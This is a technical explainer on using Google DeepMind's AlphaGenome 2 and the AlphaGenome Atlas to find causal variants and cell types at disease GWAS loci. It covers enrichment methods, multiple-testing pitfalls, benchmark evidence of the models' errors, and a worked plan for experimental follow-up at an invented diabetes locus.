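It makes use of linkage disequilibrium. A variant that people inherit together with many others is more likely to have a causal one among them, so it tends to have a stronger association. If DNA that is open in beta cells contains more than its share of causal variants, then correlation with variants in that DNA should strengthen the association further. In the absence of other biases, the expected strength of association for variant *j* is:

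$$E[\chi^2_j] = 1 + N \sum_c \tau_c\, \ell(j,c), \qquad \ell(j,c) = \sum_{k \in c} r^2_{jk}$$

Here *N* is the number of people in the study, and each *c* is a category of DNA, such as the DNA open in beta cells. The quantity $\ell(j,c)$ is the sum of the variant's correlations with all the variants in that category. The method estimates $\tau_c$, how much a variant in the category adds to the heritability of the trait (the part of the differences between people due to genetics). If the DNA open in beta cells contains 2% of all variants but accounts for 20% of the heritability, it is enriched tenfold.

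A newer method, scDRS, works with individual cells. It takes the genes with the strongest GWAS evidence, often about 1,000, and tests whether they are more active in a given cell than control genes with similar overall activity. Researchers do not need to sort the cells into types first, so scDRS can reveal that a disease involves only some of the cells labeled as one type.

Both methods average over so many signals that a few wrongly assigned genes or variants hardly affect the result. But the average describes the trait as a whole, while AlphaGenome 2 makes a separate prediction for every variant, and the cells predicted for a single variant can differ from those identified for the trait.

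In a hypothetical example, diabetes heritability is enriched tenfold in DNA that is open in beta cells and 1.5-fold in DNA that is open in fat cells. A locus has two candidate variants, J and K, that the GWAS data cannot distinguish. J lies in DNA open only in beta cells, and K lies in DNA open only in fat cells. Based on enrichment alone, J is more likely to be the causal variant, with a probability of 10/(10 + 1.5), or 87%.

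Now suppose that AlphaGenome 2 gives K a high score in fat cells and J a low one in beta cells. With the error rates from the balanced benchmark discussed earlier, a high score multiplies the odds of being causal by about 9 and a low score by 0.72. The probability that K is causal becomes:

$$P(K) = \frac{1.5 \times 9}{1.5 \times 9 + 10 \times 0.72} \approx 0.65$$

The model's prediction narrowly overturns the choice. A disease that acts mainly through beta cells can still have a locus that acts through fat. In the large diabetes GWAS, one group of 45 signals was enriched only in fat cells. But with a recall of 30%, the model could easily have missed J's effect. An experiment at this locus should test both variants, each in its own cell type.

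### The highest score among hundreds of cell types

In that example, each variant had a score in one cell type, chosen in advance. Users of a catalogue are tempted to look through all the cell types and keep the one with the highest score, which is riskier.

The table shows what happens as the number of cell types grows, assuming that a harmless variant has a 1% chance of passing a threshold by mistake in any one cell type and that the errors are independent. The last column gives the average highest score of a variant with no effect when the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1.

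| Cell types examined | Chance of at least one false lead | Average highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 |
| 30 | 26% | 0.20 |
| 300 | 95% | 0.29 |

With 300 cell types, almost every harmless variant would produce a false lead, and its highest score would typically correspond to a rise of about 22% in gene activity. A real effect of 0.20 in the right cell type would not stand out.

The errors in a real catalogue are correlated because one network makes all the predictions, and its predictions for similar cells are similar. As a result, 300 cell types may amount to only about 30 separate chances of an error. But the search also covers several variants and often several genes. With seven candidate variants and 30 chances each, the probability of at least one false lead for a single gene is 88%.

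For the same reason, high scores in five kinds of macrophage may simply share one mistake.

A user can choose the wrong cell type even when the variant is causal. Suppose its true effect is 0.50 in macrophages and 0.48 in monocytes. With independent errors of the same size as before, the predicted effect would be larger in monocytes 44% of the time. A user would do better to conclude that the variant acts in this family of cells than to base a theory on the top-ranked cell type.

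The simplest protection is to choose a few cell types before looking at the scores, and enrichment methods work well for this. If they identify beta cells, fat cells and two kinds of neuron, the researcher can examine four conditions instead of 300, but she will miss loci that act in unexpected cells.

If she does want to search all 300 cell types, she can run the same search on harmless variants for comparison. The catalogue can supply them, because most of its common variants probably have no effect on the disease. She could take 1,000 that lie about as far from genes as her candidate does, and record each one's highest score across the same cell types and a similar number of genes. Her candidate's high score is weak evidence if 80 of the 1,000 score at least as high, but it deserves an experiment if only one does. Some of the 1,000 will alter a gene's activity, which makes the comparison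 a little too strict.

### AlphaGenome Atlas

Two months before AlphaGenome 2, Google DeepMind released a much larger collection of predictions made with AlphaGenome 1. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026) describes a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data covering all 9 billion possible single-letter changes to the human genome. Fortune (2026) reports that the team also scored more than 100 million insertions and deletions seen in population databases such as the UK Biobank.

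| | AlphaGenome 2 catalogue | AlphaGenome Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | AlphaGenome 2 | AlphaGenome 1 |
| Variants | Nearly 7 million, common or trait-associated | All 9 billion single-letter changes, plus over 100 million insertions and deletions |
| Cells | Hundreds of human cell types | Hundreds of human and mouse cell types and tissues |
| Training data | Bulk and single-cell | Bulk only |
| Other contents | Enhancer–gene links | Impact scores and over 2,500 recurring DNA patterns |

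The catalogue covers fewer than one in a thousand of the changes in the Atlas. Both span hundreds of cell types and tissues, but the catalogue distinguishes between cells more finely. For example, the Atlas might show that a variant disrupts an enhancer in T cells, while AlphaGenome 2 can better predict whether it does so in resting cells, activated cells or both.

Many Atlas users will look only at its summary, the AlphaGenome Variant Impact (AVI) score. It combines AlphaGenome 1's predictions with those of AlphaMissense, an earlier Google DeepMind model that predicts the effects of changes to proteins, so it covers variants inside and outside genes. The score depends on a variant's rank:

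$$\text{AVI} = -10 \log_{10}(\text{share of variants with at least as large an impact})$$

An AVI score of 10 places a variant in the top 10%, and a score of 20 places it in the top 1%, which contains about 90 million possible changes. According to Switzerland Omics (2026), the file of scores is 88.5 gigabytes, so a laboratory can download it and label every single-letter variant in a patient's genome. Google DeepMind reports that the score is the best available on many benchmarks for harmful variants and rare diseases.

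A single score for each variant cannot show which cells the variant acts in. The Atlas breaks the score down into contributions from splicing, chromatin accessibility and other features, but users have to go back to the underlying predictions to find the cell type.

The AVI score may also undervalue the variants behind common diseases. One of its components is conservation, which measures how little a stretch of DNA has changed during evolution. Conservation helps to identify changes so harmful that natural selection removes them, but a variant can contribute to a disease without being among the most damaging changes in the genome. For example, the DNA letter that raises disease risk at the *ETS2* locus is on about three quarters of European chromosomes.

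The two resources therefore suit different searches. Doctors treating a child with an undiagnosed genetic disease may have thousands of rare variants to consider. The AVI score can shorten that list, although, as Scientific American points out, single-letter changes alone cannot fully explain every genetic disease. For a GWAS locus with seven common candidate variants, the AlphaGenome 2 catalogue is the better starting point. A researcher with a promising rare variant can use both resources, first finding the variant in the Atlas and then scoring it with AlphaGenome 2 in the few cell types that the patient's symptoms suggest.

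## Outside tests of sequence models and their known errors

Outside researchers have had AlphaGenome 2 for less than a month, and the independent tests published so far are of AlphaGenome 1. These tests are still relevant because the two models process DNA in much the same way and both were trained on reference genomes. Errors caused by the backbone or the training DNA could easily remain after the redesign, but errors caused by treating similar cells alike should at least be smaller.

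Outside researchers will also be limited at first in how they can test AlphaGenome 2. Non-commercial users can send it requests for free, but according to Gayoso and colleagues, the code and the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) will become public only after the paper is formally published. Until then, nobody outside Google DeepMind can, for example, retrain the model without the *ETS2* region.

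### Effects that shrink too fast with distance

A promoter is the stretch of DNA at the start of a gene where the cell begins copying the gene into RNA. In 2023, *Current sequence-based models capture gene expression determinants in promoters* reported that Enformer, an earlier Google DeepMind model, predicted the effects of changes to promoters well, but that models of its kind made little use of distant enhancers. AlphaGenome 1 takes in about five times as much DNA as Enformer, which makes room for many more enhancers, but it may still give them too little weight. The science journalist Béchard lists interactions across more than 100,000 letters of DNA among its weaknesses.

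Google DeepMind's own tests found that accuracy can fall over much shorter distances. Cells finish an RNA copy at a polyadenylation site, and many genes have several of these sites. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* describes a test of how well AlphaGenome 1 separated variants that change which site is used from matched controls. The area under its precision–recall curve (1 is perfect) was 0.762 for variants within 50 letters of a site, but 0.629 for all those within 10,000 letters. The model had learned the short sequence that marks a site, but it sometimes underestimated how much changes to that sequence affect the gene's expression.

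*Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth* (2026), a preprint from July, tested whether the size of AlphaGenome 1's predicted effects stays realistic for variants far from the gene. It used saturation mutagenesis data from Kircher and colleagues, who in 2019 made every possible single-letter change to a panel of disease-linked enhancers and promoters and measured the effect of each change in a reporter assay. The preprint scored 20,549 of these variants, at 15 loci, with AlphaGenome 1 and compared the spread of the predicted effects on the target gene with the spread of the measured effects.

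The ratio of the two spreads would be about the same at every locus if the model's scale were right, but it ranged from 5.79 at the promoter of *HBB*, a haemoglobin gene, to 0.03 at an enhancer of *SORT1*. The table gives seven of the 15 loci. Its last column shows how well the model ranked the variants within each locus, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Target gene | Distance to gene start (letters) | Measured spread | Predicted spread | Ratio | Rank correlation |
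|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HBB* | 47 | 0.119 | 0.687 | 5.79 | 0.46 |
| *TERT* | 65 | 0.252 | 0.300 | 1.19 | 0.52 |
| *LDLR* | 79 | 0.237 | 0.137 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| *RET* | 9,710 | 0.074 | 0.033 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| *TCF7L2* | 48,297 | 0.059 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| *SORT1* | 122,967 | 0.237 | 0.008 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| *MYC* | 335,101 | 0.059 | 0.012 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Across all 15 loci, the ratio fell with distance from the gene's start (rank correlation −0.80). The median was 2.26 for elements within 500 letters of the start and 0.10 for those at least 10,000 letters away.

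The same threshold therefore can't be used across the whole genome. A score of 0.1 is about a seventh of the usual spread at the *HBB* promoter, where it is almost uninformative, but more than 12 times the usual spread at the *SORT1* enhancer. When the author pooled the variants from all the loci and ranked them by raw score, a variant with a measurable effect ranked above one without an effect only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Rescaling the scores within each locus raised this to 59%, but with so few loci the improvement could be due to chance.

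The comparison is open to a serious objection, because a reporter assay puts the enhancer right beside the reporter gene and so removes the distance whose effect is in question. In the genome, the *SORT1* enhancer lies 123,000 letters from its gene and probably shares control of it with other enhancers. A one-letter change there should affect the natural gene less than it affects the reporter, so some of the shrinkage in AlphaGenome 1's predictions is presumably correct. The preprint acknowledges that reporter activity need not match the effect on the native gene, but it does not separate this difference from model error, so how much of the shrinkage is error remains uncertain.

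Measured effects vary equally at the *LDLR* promoter and the distant *SORT1* enhancer, but the model's predicted effects were 17 times smaller at the enhancer. It still ranked the variants almost as well there (0.19) as at the promoter (0.23). Even the ranking is only moderately good. C228T in the *TERT* promoter, the best-known non-coding mutation in cancer, had the largest measured effect of 777 variants in cells from a brain tumour. AlphaGenome 1 ranked it 14th, so a laboratory would have found it by testing the top 20 predictions, but not by testing only the first.

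The scale matters most when identifying which gene a variant affects. Suppose a variant raises the activity of a gene 200,000 letters away by 20% and that of a neighbouring gene by 5%. If the model underestimates distant effects fivefold, it predicts 4% for the distant gene and 5% for the neighbour, and picks the wrong gene. This is the same error that the nearest-gene rule makes at *ETS2*.

Identifying the cell type is safer than identifying the gene, because a gene is the same distance from the variant in every cell type. With a fivefold underestimate in both cell types, true effects of 20% in macrophages and 2% in T cells would become 4% and 0.4%. Macrophages would still rank first if the model's other errors were small enough. Predictions of chromatin accessibility are safer still. In a separate check of 4,800 control variants around 12 genes, the spread of AlphaGenome 1's RNA predictions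 fell about 25-fold between the promoter and 100,000 letters away, while the spread of its accessibility predictions only halved. At the invented diabetes locus, the model could therefore predict that D closes an enhancer in beta cells and still give every distant gene a score close to zero. The researcher would then know which cell type the variant acts in, but not which gene to study.

If AlphaGenome 1's ranks compare variants across the whole genome, a distant variant whose score is too small will also rank too low. Keeping the highest of many ranks produces false leads, as it does with raw scores. *GIA* (2026), a study of variants associated with the DNA methylation sites that researchers use to estimate biological age, recorded both the median and the highest of AlphaGenome 1's ranks across blood tracks. Comparing the two helps distinguish a variant that ranks high in only one track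 from one that ranks high in most of them.

AlphaGenome 2 probably reduces the error at long distances. Gayoso and colleagues report better linking of distant enhancers to their genes, and at the *ETS2* locus the model identified a gene 290,000 letters away. But a model can link enhancers to the right genes and still underestimate the effects, because a linking test measures how well the candidates are ranked, not whether their scores are the right size. No one has tested whether a score of 0.1 now means the same thing at *HBB* and at *SORT1*.

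The preprint also describes a simpler hazard. The position of C228T differs by 115 letters between two versions of the human reference genome. When given the old position, AlphaGenome 1's online service returned a score without an error message, even though the current genome has a different letter there from the one in the request. A researcher who copies positions from an older article could therefore get plausible scores for the wrong variants.

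### Average effects and differences between cells

AlphaGenome 1's main weakness was telling cells apart, and an independent benchmark has now measured it. *BEND 2.0* (Bjerregaard, Antoniadis and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of DNA models on data from a massively parallel reporter assay, which had measured the effects of the same mutations in two cell lines, HepG2 from a liver cancer and K562 from a leukaemia. For each mutation, the researchers calculated the mean of its two effects and the difference between them. They then checked how well each model predicted the mean and the difference within each of 128 regulatory elements.

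AlphaGenome 1 reached an average correlation of 0.532 for the mean effect and 0.398 for the difference, using its ordinary outputs and no training on the assay. A version of NTv3 came second among the models compared on both measures. Its correlation dropped more, from 0.492 for the mean effect to 0.256 for the difference, even though the researchers had fitted its final layer to such data. Enformer reached 0.282 for the difference.

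Some of this drop is unavoidable, because the difference between two effects is usually smaller than the effects themselves. Suppose that a mutation's true effects are 0.40 in HepG2 and 0.30 in K562, and that a model's errors on the two are independent and typically 0.05. Its error will be about 10% of the mean (0.035 out of 0.35) but about 70% of the difference (0.07 out of 0.10). Experimental noise also distorts the difference proportionally more than the mean, so even a perfect model would look worse when tested on differences.

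The result is still sobering, because HepG2 and K562 should be easy to tell apart. They come from different organs, and laboratories have measured both in great detail. A geneticist who wants to know whether a variant acts in resting or activated T cells needs a much finer distinction, and a model with a good average correlation could still be of little help. However, the assay tests DNA outside its natural chromatin, so it leaves out information that helps in practice. If an enhancer is closed in one of two cell types, a model that predicts accessibility can use this to tell them apart.

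In a second, easier test, Bjerregaard and colleagues took the models' predictions of gene activity in 51 human tissues, for genes they had set aside, and tried to match each predicted profile to the right tissue. AlphaGenome 1's profiles matched the right tissue in 35 of the 51 cases (68.6%). Random guessing would achieve 2%, and profiles measured in a separate group of donors achieved 99%. The other 16 predicted profiles looked more like a different tissue, even though the test used whole tissues and the activity of thousands of genes.

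The benchmark also provides a hint about the source of the errors. The researchers fitted a new final layer to AlphaGenome 1's internal representation of the DNA to test whether that representation held information about cells that the model's outputs don't use. The correlation for the difference between HepG2 and K562 rose only from 0.398 to 0.402, which fits the finding by Gayoso and colleagues that supplying the condition only at the output stage brings little benefit. But the new layer raised AlphaGenome 1's score from 0.384 to 0.515 on a related task, choosing sequences that are active in one cell type and quiet in others.

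This is the error that AlphaGenome 2 addresses most directly, by supplying the condition from the earliest layers and training on single-cell data. Its higher recall on TenK10K is good indirect evidence that the change worked. BEND 2.0 has no published result for AlphaGenome 2, so the size of the improvement on this measure is unknown. A much larger rise in the correlation for the difference than in the one for the mean would be strong evidence that the model had become better at distinguishing cells. A similar rise in both would suggest a better model in general.

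### Differences between people

Predicting the effect of one variant is easier than predicting the combined effect of many. Each person carries thousands of variants within a million letters of any gene, and a complete model would predict the gene's activity from all of them together. To test this, researchers take people whose DNA and gene activity have both been measured, insert each person's variants into the reference sequence, and use the model to predict the gene's activity. For each gene, they then correlate the predictions with the measurements across people.

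Studies from 2023 showed that the models of the time often failed this test. They could tell highly active genes from less active ones, but when comparing people, they predicted higher activity of many genes in those whose activity was actually lower. For a drug developer, this kind of error can be worse than having no prediction.

Modest errors can produce a negative correlation across people, because linkage disequilibrium determines which of the model's errors add up. In an invented example, an A raises a gene's activity by 0.30 units, and people who inherit the A nearly always inherit a harmless T close by. The model predicts +0.05 for the A and, wrongly, −0.10 for the T. Its prediction for the A has the right direction, but its total for people who carry both is −0.05, so the correlation across people is negative.

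In 2025, *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations* found that AlphaGenome 1 did better than Enformer on data from GTEx, a collection of tissues from deceased donors. It reports an odds ratio of 3.0 for predicting the direction of expression. If this means that AlphaGenome 1's odds of being right were three times Enformer's, AlphaGenome 1 would be right three quarters of the time where Enformer was right half the time. For some genes, a negative correlation became positive. This is a large improvement, but there is still a considerable risk that the predicted direction for any one gene is wrong.

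The effect of one variant can depend on its neighbours, and BEND 2.0, from 2026, tests how well models predict this. Its data include 68,026 mutations in 114 regulatory elements, each measured on two versions of the element that differ at one other letter. The correlation between AlphaGenome 1's predicted changes in effect between the two versions and the measured changes was only 0.260, although this beat the other models. It did best when the two letters were within ten positions of each other, where they are likely to fall in the same binding site.

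These interactions contributed little to the total effects. Removing the model's predictions of them lowered its overall correlation only from 0.528 to 0.521. Scoring a variant in the reference sequence, as both AlphaGenome models normally do, is therefore a reasonable shortcut for most variants, but it will give misleading results in the minority of cases where a nearby letter changes the variant's effect.

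AlphaGenome 2 does not resolve the central difficulty, because its training DNA still comes from reference genomes and it has never been trained on differences between people. Its improved results on the direction of eQTLs come from single variants that researchers could fine-map. This improvement should help when the effects of a person's variants are added up, but small errors on thousands of harmless variants could still outweigh the gain. Running the GTEx test with AlphaGenome 2 would show how much has changed.

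### Ancestry in the GWAS and in the cells

Most GWAS participants have European ancestry, which limits what any sequence model can explain, because the model can interpret only the loci that a GWAS has found. Newzroom dot Africa cites a 2022 blood pressure study with about 1,028,980 European participants, while African cohorts such as AWI-Gen are far smaller.

The difference in size can cause a variant to be missed completely. Suppose that a variant shifts blood pressure by 0.05 standard deviations per copy and is present on 20% of chromosomes in an African population but only 0.1% in Europe. The formula used earlier for the strength of eQTL associations gives an expected *z* of 2.2 in a European study of a million people and 2.8 in an African study of 10,000. The usual GWAS threshold is about 5.5, so neither study would find the variant. The expected *z* would reach the threshold in an African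 study of about 37,000 people, but a European study would need almost six million.

AlphaGenome 2 does not address this bias. It can score the variant, but without a GWAS signal researchers have no reason to score it and don't know which disease to link it to. Larger African studies would also improve fine-mapping at known loci, because African populations have the greatest genetic diversity and different patterns of linkage disequilibrium.

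Bias in the cells used for training is a separate and probably smaller problem. Transcription factors such as PU.1 work much the same way in everyone, so what the model learns about their binding sites from European donors should apply to other people. The 100 million cell profiles used to train AlphaGenome 2 come from 68 tissues, but they may still include few African donors.

The gaps could matter in two ways. First, ancestry often goes together with where people live and which infections they get. If the atlases contain few cells from people with repeated malaria, for instance, the model may represent the resulting immune cell states poorly. Laboratories in affected regions can partly compensate by submitting their own cells to the cell encoder, but its predictions are least reliable for cells unlike those in its training data. Second, in a more diverse population, a chromosome is likely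 to differ from the reference at more of the letters near a variant, and AlphaGenome 1 predicts interactions between nearby letters poorly.

Researchers could separate the two biases by comparing the model's recall for fine-mapped eQTLs from African and European donors, matched for cell type and effect size. A gap would suggest a problem with the model or its training cells. If there were no gap, the shortage of explained loci in African populations would come mainly from the GWAS, and the remedy would be to recruit more participants.

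## How researchers use the model on a disease locus

Scientists have commented on AlphaGenome 2 since its release on 11 November 2026, but no outside group appears to have published a finding made with it. Less than a month has passed, so a group that got a promising prediction on the first day would probably still be preparing the cells to test it.

The comments show that researchers care about predictions for specific cell types and states. James Lee, whose group explained the *ETS2* locus, said that AlphaGenome 1's lack of cell-type specificity had made it less useful to his group. Sarah Teichmann, a Cambridge professor who co-founded the Human Cell Atlas, was most excited that AlphaGenome 2 adapts to new single-cell data without retraining, 文婷 reports. Teichmann added that the model needs only a few cells to predict how variants act in a newly measured cell state. Both scientists were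 giving opinions about what the model makes possible, not reporting new results.

### Access and computing cost

The model runs on Google's servers, and researchers use it from their own programs through an API. According to *AlphaGenome 2 출시* (박정환, 2026), a post on the PyTorchKR forum, the API is free for non-commercial research, while commercial use is in private preview. Newcomers can start with interactive tutorials in Google Colab, which lets them run code from a web browser.

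Google DeepMind forbids users to train other machine-learning models on the API's outputs or to base clinical decisions on them, and it has not validated the model for clinical use. A hospital's research group could therefore use a score to choose which variant to study, but a doctor could not use it to diagnose a patient. The same restrictions apply to scores from the AlphaGenome Atlas. Scientific American notes that drugmakers will have to license the Atlas, whereas the database of Google DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold was free.

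Groups that want predictions for their own cells have to send the cells' gene activity data to Google, so a group working with patient samples should first check that the patients' consent allows this.

AlphaGenome 2 also needs far more computation than AlphaGenome 1 to cover many cell types. Suppose one run of either model takes one second on one chip. AlphaGenome 1 returns predictions for every tissue in a single run, so scoring all 9 billion single-letter changes takes about 9 billion runs, or ten days on 10,000 chips. AlphaGenome 2 needs a separate run for each condition, so with 300 conditions the same job takes 2.7 trillion runs, or more than eight years on those chips. This makes an AlphaGenome 2 version of the Atlas impractical for now. At the same rate, the nearly 7 million variants that Google DeepMind did score would take about two and a half days.

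Supplying the cell-type condition at the first layers makes the model more accurate but requires more computation, because almost nothing computed for a macrophage can be reused for a T cell. If the condition entered only at the end of the network, the earlier layers could process each sequence once and reuse the result for every cell type.

Studying a single locus still takes few predictions. Scoring seven variants in four cell types, for example, takes 28. Google DeepMind's *Exploring the genome with AlphaGenome*, written for the first model, describes the API as well suited to thousands of predictions but probably unsuitable for more than a million. A project on all 1,289 type 2 diabetes signals, with 20 candidate variants per signal and 40 cell types, would need just over a million.

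### Choosing the variants

Suppose a researcher studies the invented diabetes locus from earlier, which has seven candidate variants, A to G. Fine-mapping gave C a probability of 0.41 and D, the true causal variant, 0.30.

She should score all seven, because leaving out the unlikely ones saves almost nothing. She should also score any variants that people usually inherit with C but that the GWAS did not measure, since one of them could be causal.

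Next, she has to check the positions. AlphaGenome 2 uses hg38, the current standard version of the human reference genome for most such work, so she has to convert positions from studies that used an older one. The software may not detect a mistake, because when it predicts the measurements for both versions of a sequence, it inserts the letters the user supplies even if the supposed reference letter does not match the genome.

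This freedom is useful at loci like *ETS2*, where the reference genome probably contains the risk letter. The researcher can enter the protective letter as the reference and the risk letter as the alternative. A rise in activity is then the predicted effect of the risk letter.

A researcher can choose among four sequence lengths, from 16,384 to 1,048,576 letters. Google DeepMind recommends the longest for accuracy, and some loci require it. For example, the start of *ETS2* is about 290,000 letters from its variant, but a window of 524,288 letters centred on that variant reaches only 262,144 letters in each direction.

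Genetic evidence can still outweigh the model's prediction. If a larger or more diverse GWAS moved D's probability close to zero, that would be strong evidence against D, even if the model gave it a high score.

### Choosing the cells

The researcher can use the GWAS to decide which cells to try. If the signal is associated with poor insulin release, it resembles the diabetes clusters that were enriched in the pancreatic islets. She might then choose beta cells, neighbouring alpha cells and fat cells, with T cells as a comparison in which she expects no effect. She should write down the list before she looks at any scores.

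All four are common cell types, so she can start with the catalogue of reference conditions. If she has single-cell RNA data from people with diabetes, she can also encode their beta cells, up to 256 at a time. It is better to encode each donor's cells separately at first. Suppose D's score for some gene is −0.40 with one donor's cells and −0.05 with another's. The donors' cells may be in different states, or the encoder's output may reflect a difference in how the laboratory handled the samples. Either way, a single score for "diabetic beta cells" would be misleading.

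Before trusting a predicted effect, she can check whether the model's predictions for the unaltered DNA match measurements. If she has encoded her own cells, gene activity is a weak check because the encoder has already received those measurements. Chromatin accessibility is a better check because the encoder uses only RNA data. If measured maps of islet cells show that the DNA around D is closed in beta cells, a prediction that D acts through an enhancer in those cells is probably wrong.

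### Comparing the scores

Suppose D scores −0.42 for gene 1 in beta cells, a fall in activity of about 25%, and close to zero in the other three cell types. C scores close to zero everywhere. The model also predicts that D makes the surrounding DNA less open in beta cells, which suggests that D weakens an enhancer. The researcher would have less reason to believe the score if the model predicted a change in the gene's activity but no change in accessibility, histone marks or anything else.

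She also has to rule out an effect on splicing. A variant inside a gene can change how cells join the pieces of RNA without changing the total amount of RNA, so the activity score could miss the effect. Google DeepMind recommends combining three splicing scores, after dividing the splice-junction score by five, and using conditions for which laboratories have measured splicing or full-length RNA. A high splicing score for E would make it a serious alternative to D.

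To show whether a score such as −0.42 is large, AlphaGenome 1 ranks it against the scores of common variants, on a scale from −1 to 1. Google DeepMind's *Scoring and visualizing a single variant* computes 38,357 scores across the model's outputs for the chromosome 22 variant from the earlier tutorial. Five of the chromatin accessibility scores show why the ranks matter.

| Cell type | Raw score | Rank against common variants |
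|---|---|---|
| T cell | −0.102 | −0.966 |
| CD4-positive T cell | −0.113 | −0.956 |
| Natural killer cell | −0.032 | −0.847 |
| B cell | 0.032 | 0.738 |
| Motor neuron | −0.009 | −0.259 |

Natural killer cells and B cells have raw scores of the same size, but the score for natural killer cells has a more extreme rank. CD4-positive T cells have a larger raw score than T cells in general but a slightly less extreme rank. Comparing raw scores can therefore put cell types in the wrong order.

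With AlphaGenome 2, the researcher has to create her own ranks. She could take 500 control variants that lie about as far from the start of an active gene as D does and score them in the same four conditions, which takes 2,000 predictions. If 4 of the 500 score at least as far from zero as D in beta cells, D is in the top 1%:

$$\frac{4 + 1}{500 + 1} \approx 0.01$$

The added ones count D itself, which keeps the result from reaching zero when no control scores as high.

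Most of these controls will lie in DNA that is closed in beta cells, where hardly any variant has an effect. D could stand out among them just because it lies in an enhancer. A stricter test uses 500 variants in DNA that is open in beta cells. If 40 of them score at least as high as D, the share rises to about 8%. D would still be the best candidate at the locus, but the evidence that this particular letter matters would be much weaker than it seemed from the first comparison. If 200 scored that high, the score would be little reason to prefer D to any other variant in an active enhancer.

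### Choosing an experiment

The prediction is that D is the causal variant, that it lowers the activity of gene 1, and that it does so in beta cells. Each part could be wrong separately, and the table shows which experiments could test it.

| Experiment | Expected if the prediction is right | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Silence the enhancer around D in beta cells | Gene 1's activity falls by at least 25% | Gene 1's activity hardly changes |
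| Count gene 1's RNA from each chromosome in beta cells with one copy of D's alternative letter | About 43% comes from the chromosome with that letter | About 50% comes from each |
| Edit D alone in beta cells | Gene 1's activity falls by about 25% | It stays the same or rises |
| Edit C alone in beta cells | Little change | Gene 1's activity falls as much as with D |
| Edit D alone in fat cells | Little change | Gene 1's activity falls as much as in beta cells |

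Silencing the enhancer is a good first experiment because it sets a rough limit on what the variant can do. If switching off the whole enhancer lowers gene 1's activity by only 5%, a variant that only weakens the enhancer is unlikely to lower that activity by 25%. A small fall can also mean that the silencing failed, which the researcher has to check, or that another enhancer compensated for the loss. A large fall would support the link between the enhancer and gene 1 but would not distinguish D from other variants in the same enhancer.

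Existing eQTL data are even easier to check, but a negative result would mean little here. The model predicts a 25% drop only on the chromosome carrying the letter, so someone with one copy would have only about 12.5% less of the gene's RNA in total. Suppose that gene 1's activity typically varies by 50% between donors and 30% of chromosomes carry the letter. A study of 446 islet donors would then give an expected *z* of about 3.4 by the formula used earlier, well short of the 5 or so it needs. The effect would be even harder to see in whole islets, because they also contain other cells.

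Editing D tests the prediction most directly. The researcher could compare four groups of cells that have both copies edited with four unedited groups. If gene 1's activity typically varies by 10% between groups of the same kind, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 17 percentage points either way. A measured difference near zero would rule out the predicted 25% fall but not a 10% fall.

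The cells in the experiment also have to match those in the prediction. Human beta cells are hard to obtain, so the laboratory may use a cell line or grow beta cells from stem cells. Before she edits anything, the researcher can measure gene activity in those cells, encode them and score D again. If the model no longer predicts an effect in the cell line, finding no effect there would not count against the prediction for beta cells in the body.

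Even if she got every result in the table's middle column, she would still have to show that gene 1 matters for diabetes. She could lower its activity in beta cells by 25%, then measure the cells' survival and how much insulin they release in response to glucose. If both stayed normal, the change in gene 1's activity might be harmless, and the variant could raise the risk through another gene or cell type.

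### What AlphaGenome 1 and its Atlas have yielded

AlphaGenome 1 has a longer record, and findings made with its Atlas are the best available guide to what AlphaGenome 2 might produce. Google DeepMind presented four such findings in September 2026 but describes experimental confirmation for only one, a variant in a rare disease. The researchers behind all four also co-wrote the Atlas preprint, so the findings do not yet show how well the Atlas works for people without close contact with its developers.

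The confirmed variant affects *DNM1*, a gene strongly linked to epileptic encephalopathy, a group of severe childhood epilepsies. Laura Covill and Anne O'Donnell-Luria of the Broad Institute and their colleagues were looking for variants that earlier research on unsolved rare diseases had missed. They ranked the candidates by the Atlas's impact score, and the underlying predictions suggested that the variant creates a false splice site, which makes the cell produce an abnormally long protein. Experimental screens confirmed the prediction and found nearby variants with similar effects.

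This is a success because the model supplied both the candidate and a specific mechanism that a laboratory could test. The problem was easier than most GWAS loci because doctors already knew that faults in *DNM1* cause this kind of disease, and a false splice site can do a lot of damage. The researcher at the diabetes locus has to find an unknown gene and a much smaller effect that may exist in only one cell type. One solved case also doesn't establish a success rate, which would require knowing how many cases the team searched.

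Gareth Hawkes of the University of Exeter used the Atlas to look for rare non-coding variants that affect protein levels. By grouping variants by their predicted effects, Hawkes found 22% more non-coding associations in whole-genome data from more than 54,000 UK Biobank participants. Some involved levels of PLA2G7, a protein linked to ageing, and EGLN1, which helps cells sense oxygen.

An invented example shows why grouping variants helps. Near one gene there are 20 rare variants, each carried by five people. Four of the variants lower the protein's level by one standard deviation, and the other 16 have no effect. The strength of the signal is roughly the average effect multiplied by the square root of the number of carriers.

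| Variants tested together | Carriers | Average effect | Expected *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful variant | 5 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| All 20 variants | 100 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| The four harmful variants and one harmless one | 25 | 0.8 | 4.0 |

A model that removes most of the harmless variants nearly doubles the signal, even though it makes a mistake. Mistakes therefore matter less here than when choosing a single variant at a locus. The evidence is also better than a prediction alone, because the associations come from protein levels measured in people. But an association with a group of variants does not prove that any one of them has an effect. Proving that would still require an experiment.

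Julia Zeitlinger and Melanie Weilert of the Stowers Institute used the Atlas's recurring DNA patterns to study how transcription factors work. They separated factors that only change how accessible the DNA is from those that can also turn genes on and off. If a variant like D disrupts a binding site for a factor that only changes accessibility, a change in accessibility would be weaker evidence of a change in gene activity.

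Hawkes also searched for rare variants associated with body mass index. Out of hundreds of millions of non-coding variants in the UK Biobank, Hawkes kept the 1% with the highest predicted impact and identified 19 regions. An obvious next step is to find the cells in which these variants act. A researcher could use AlphaGenome 2 to score the variants in each region in several kinds of neuron and in fat cells, then compare the scores with those of rare control variants from the same regions.
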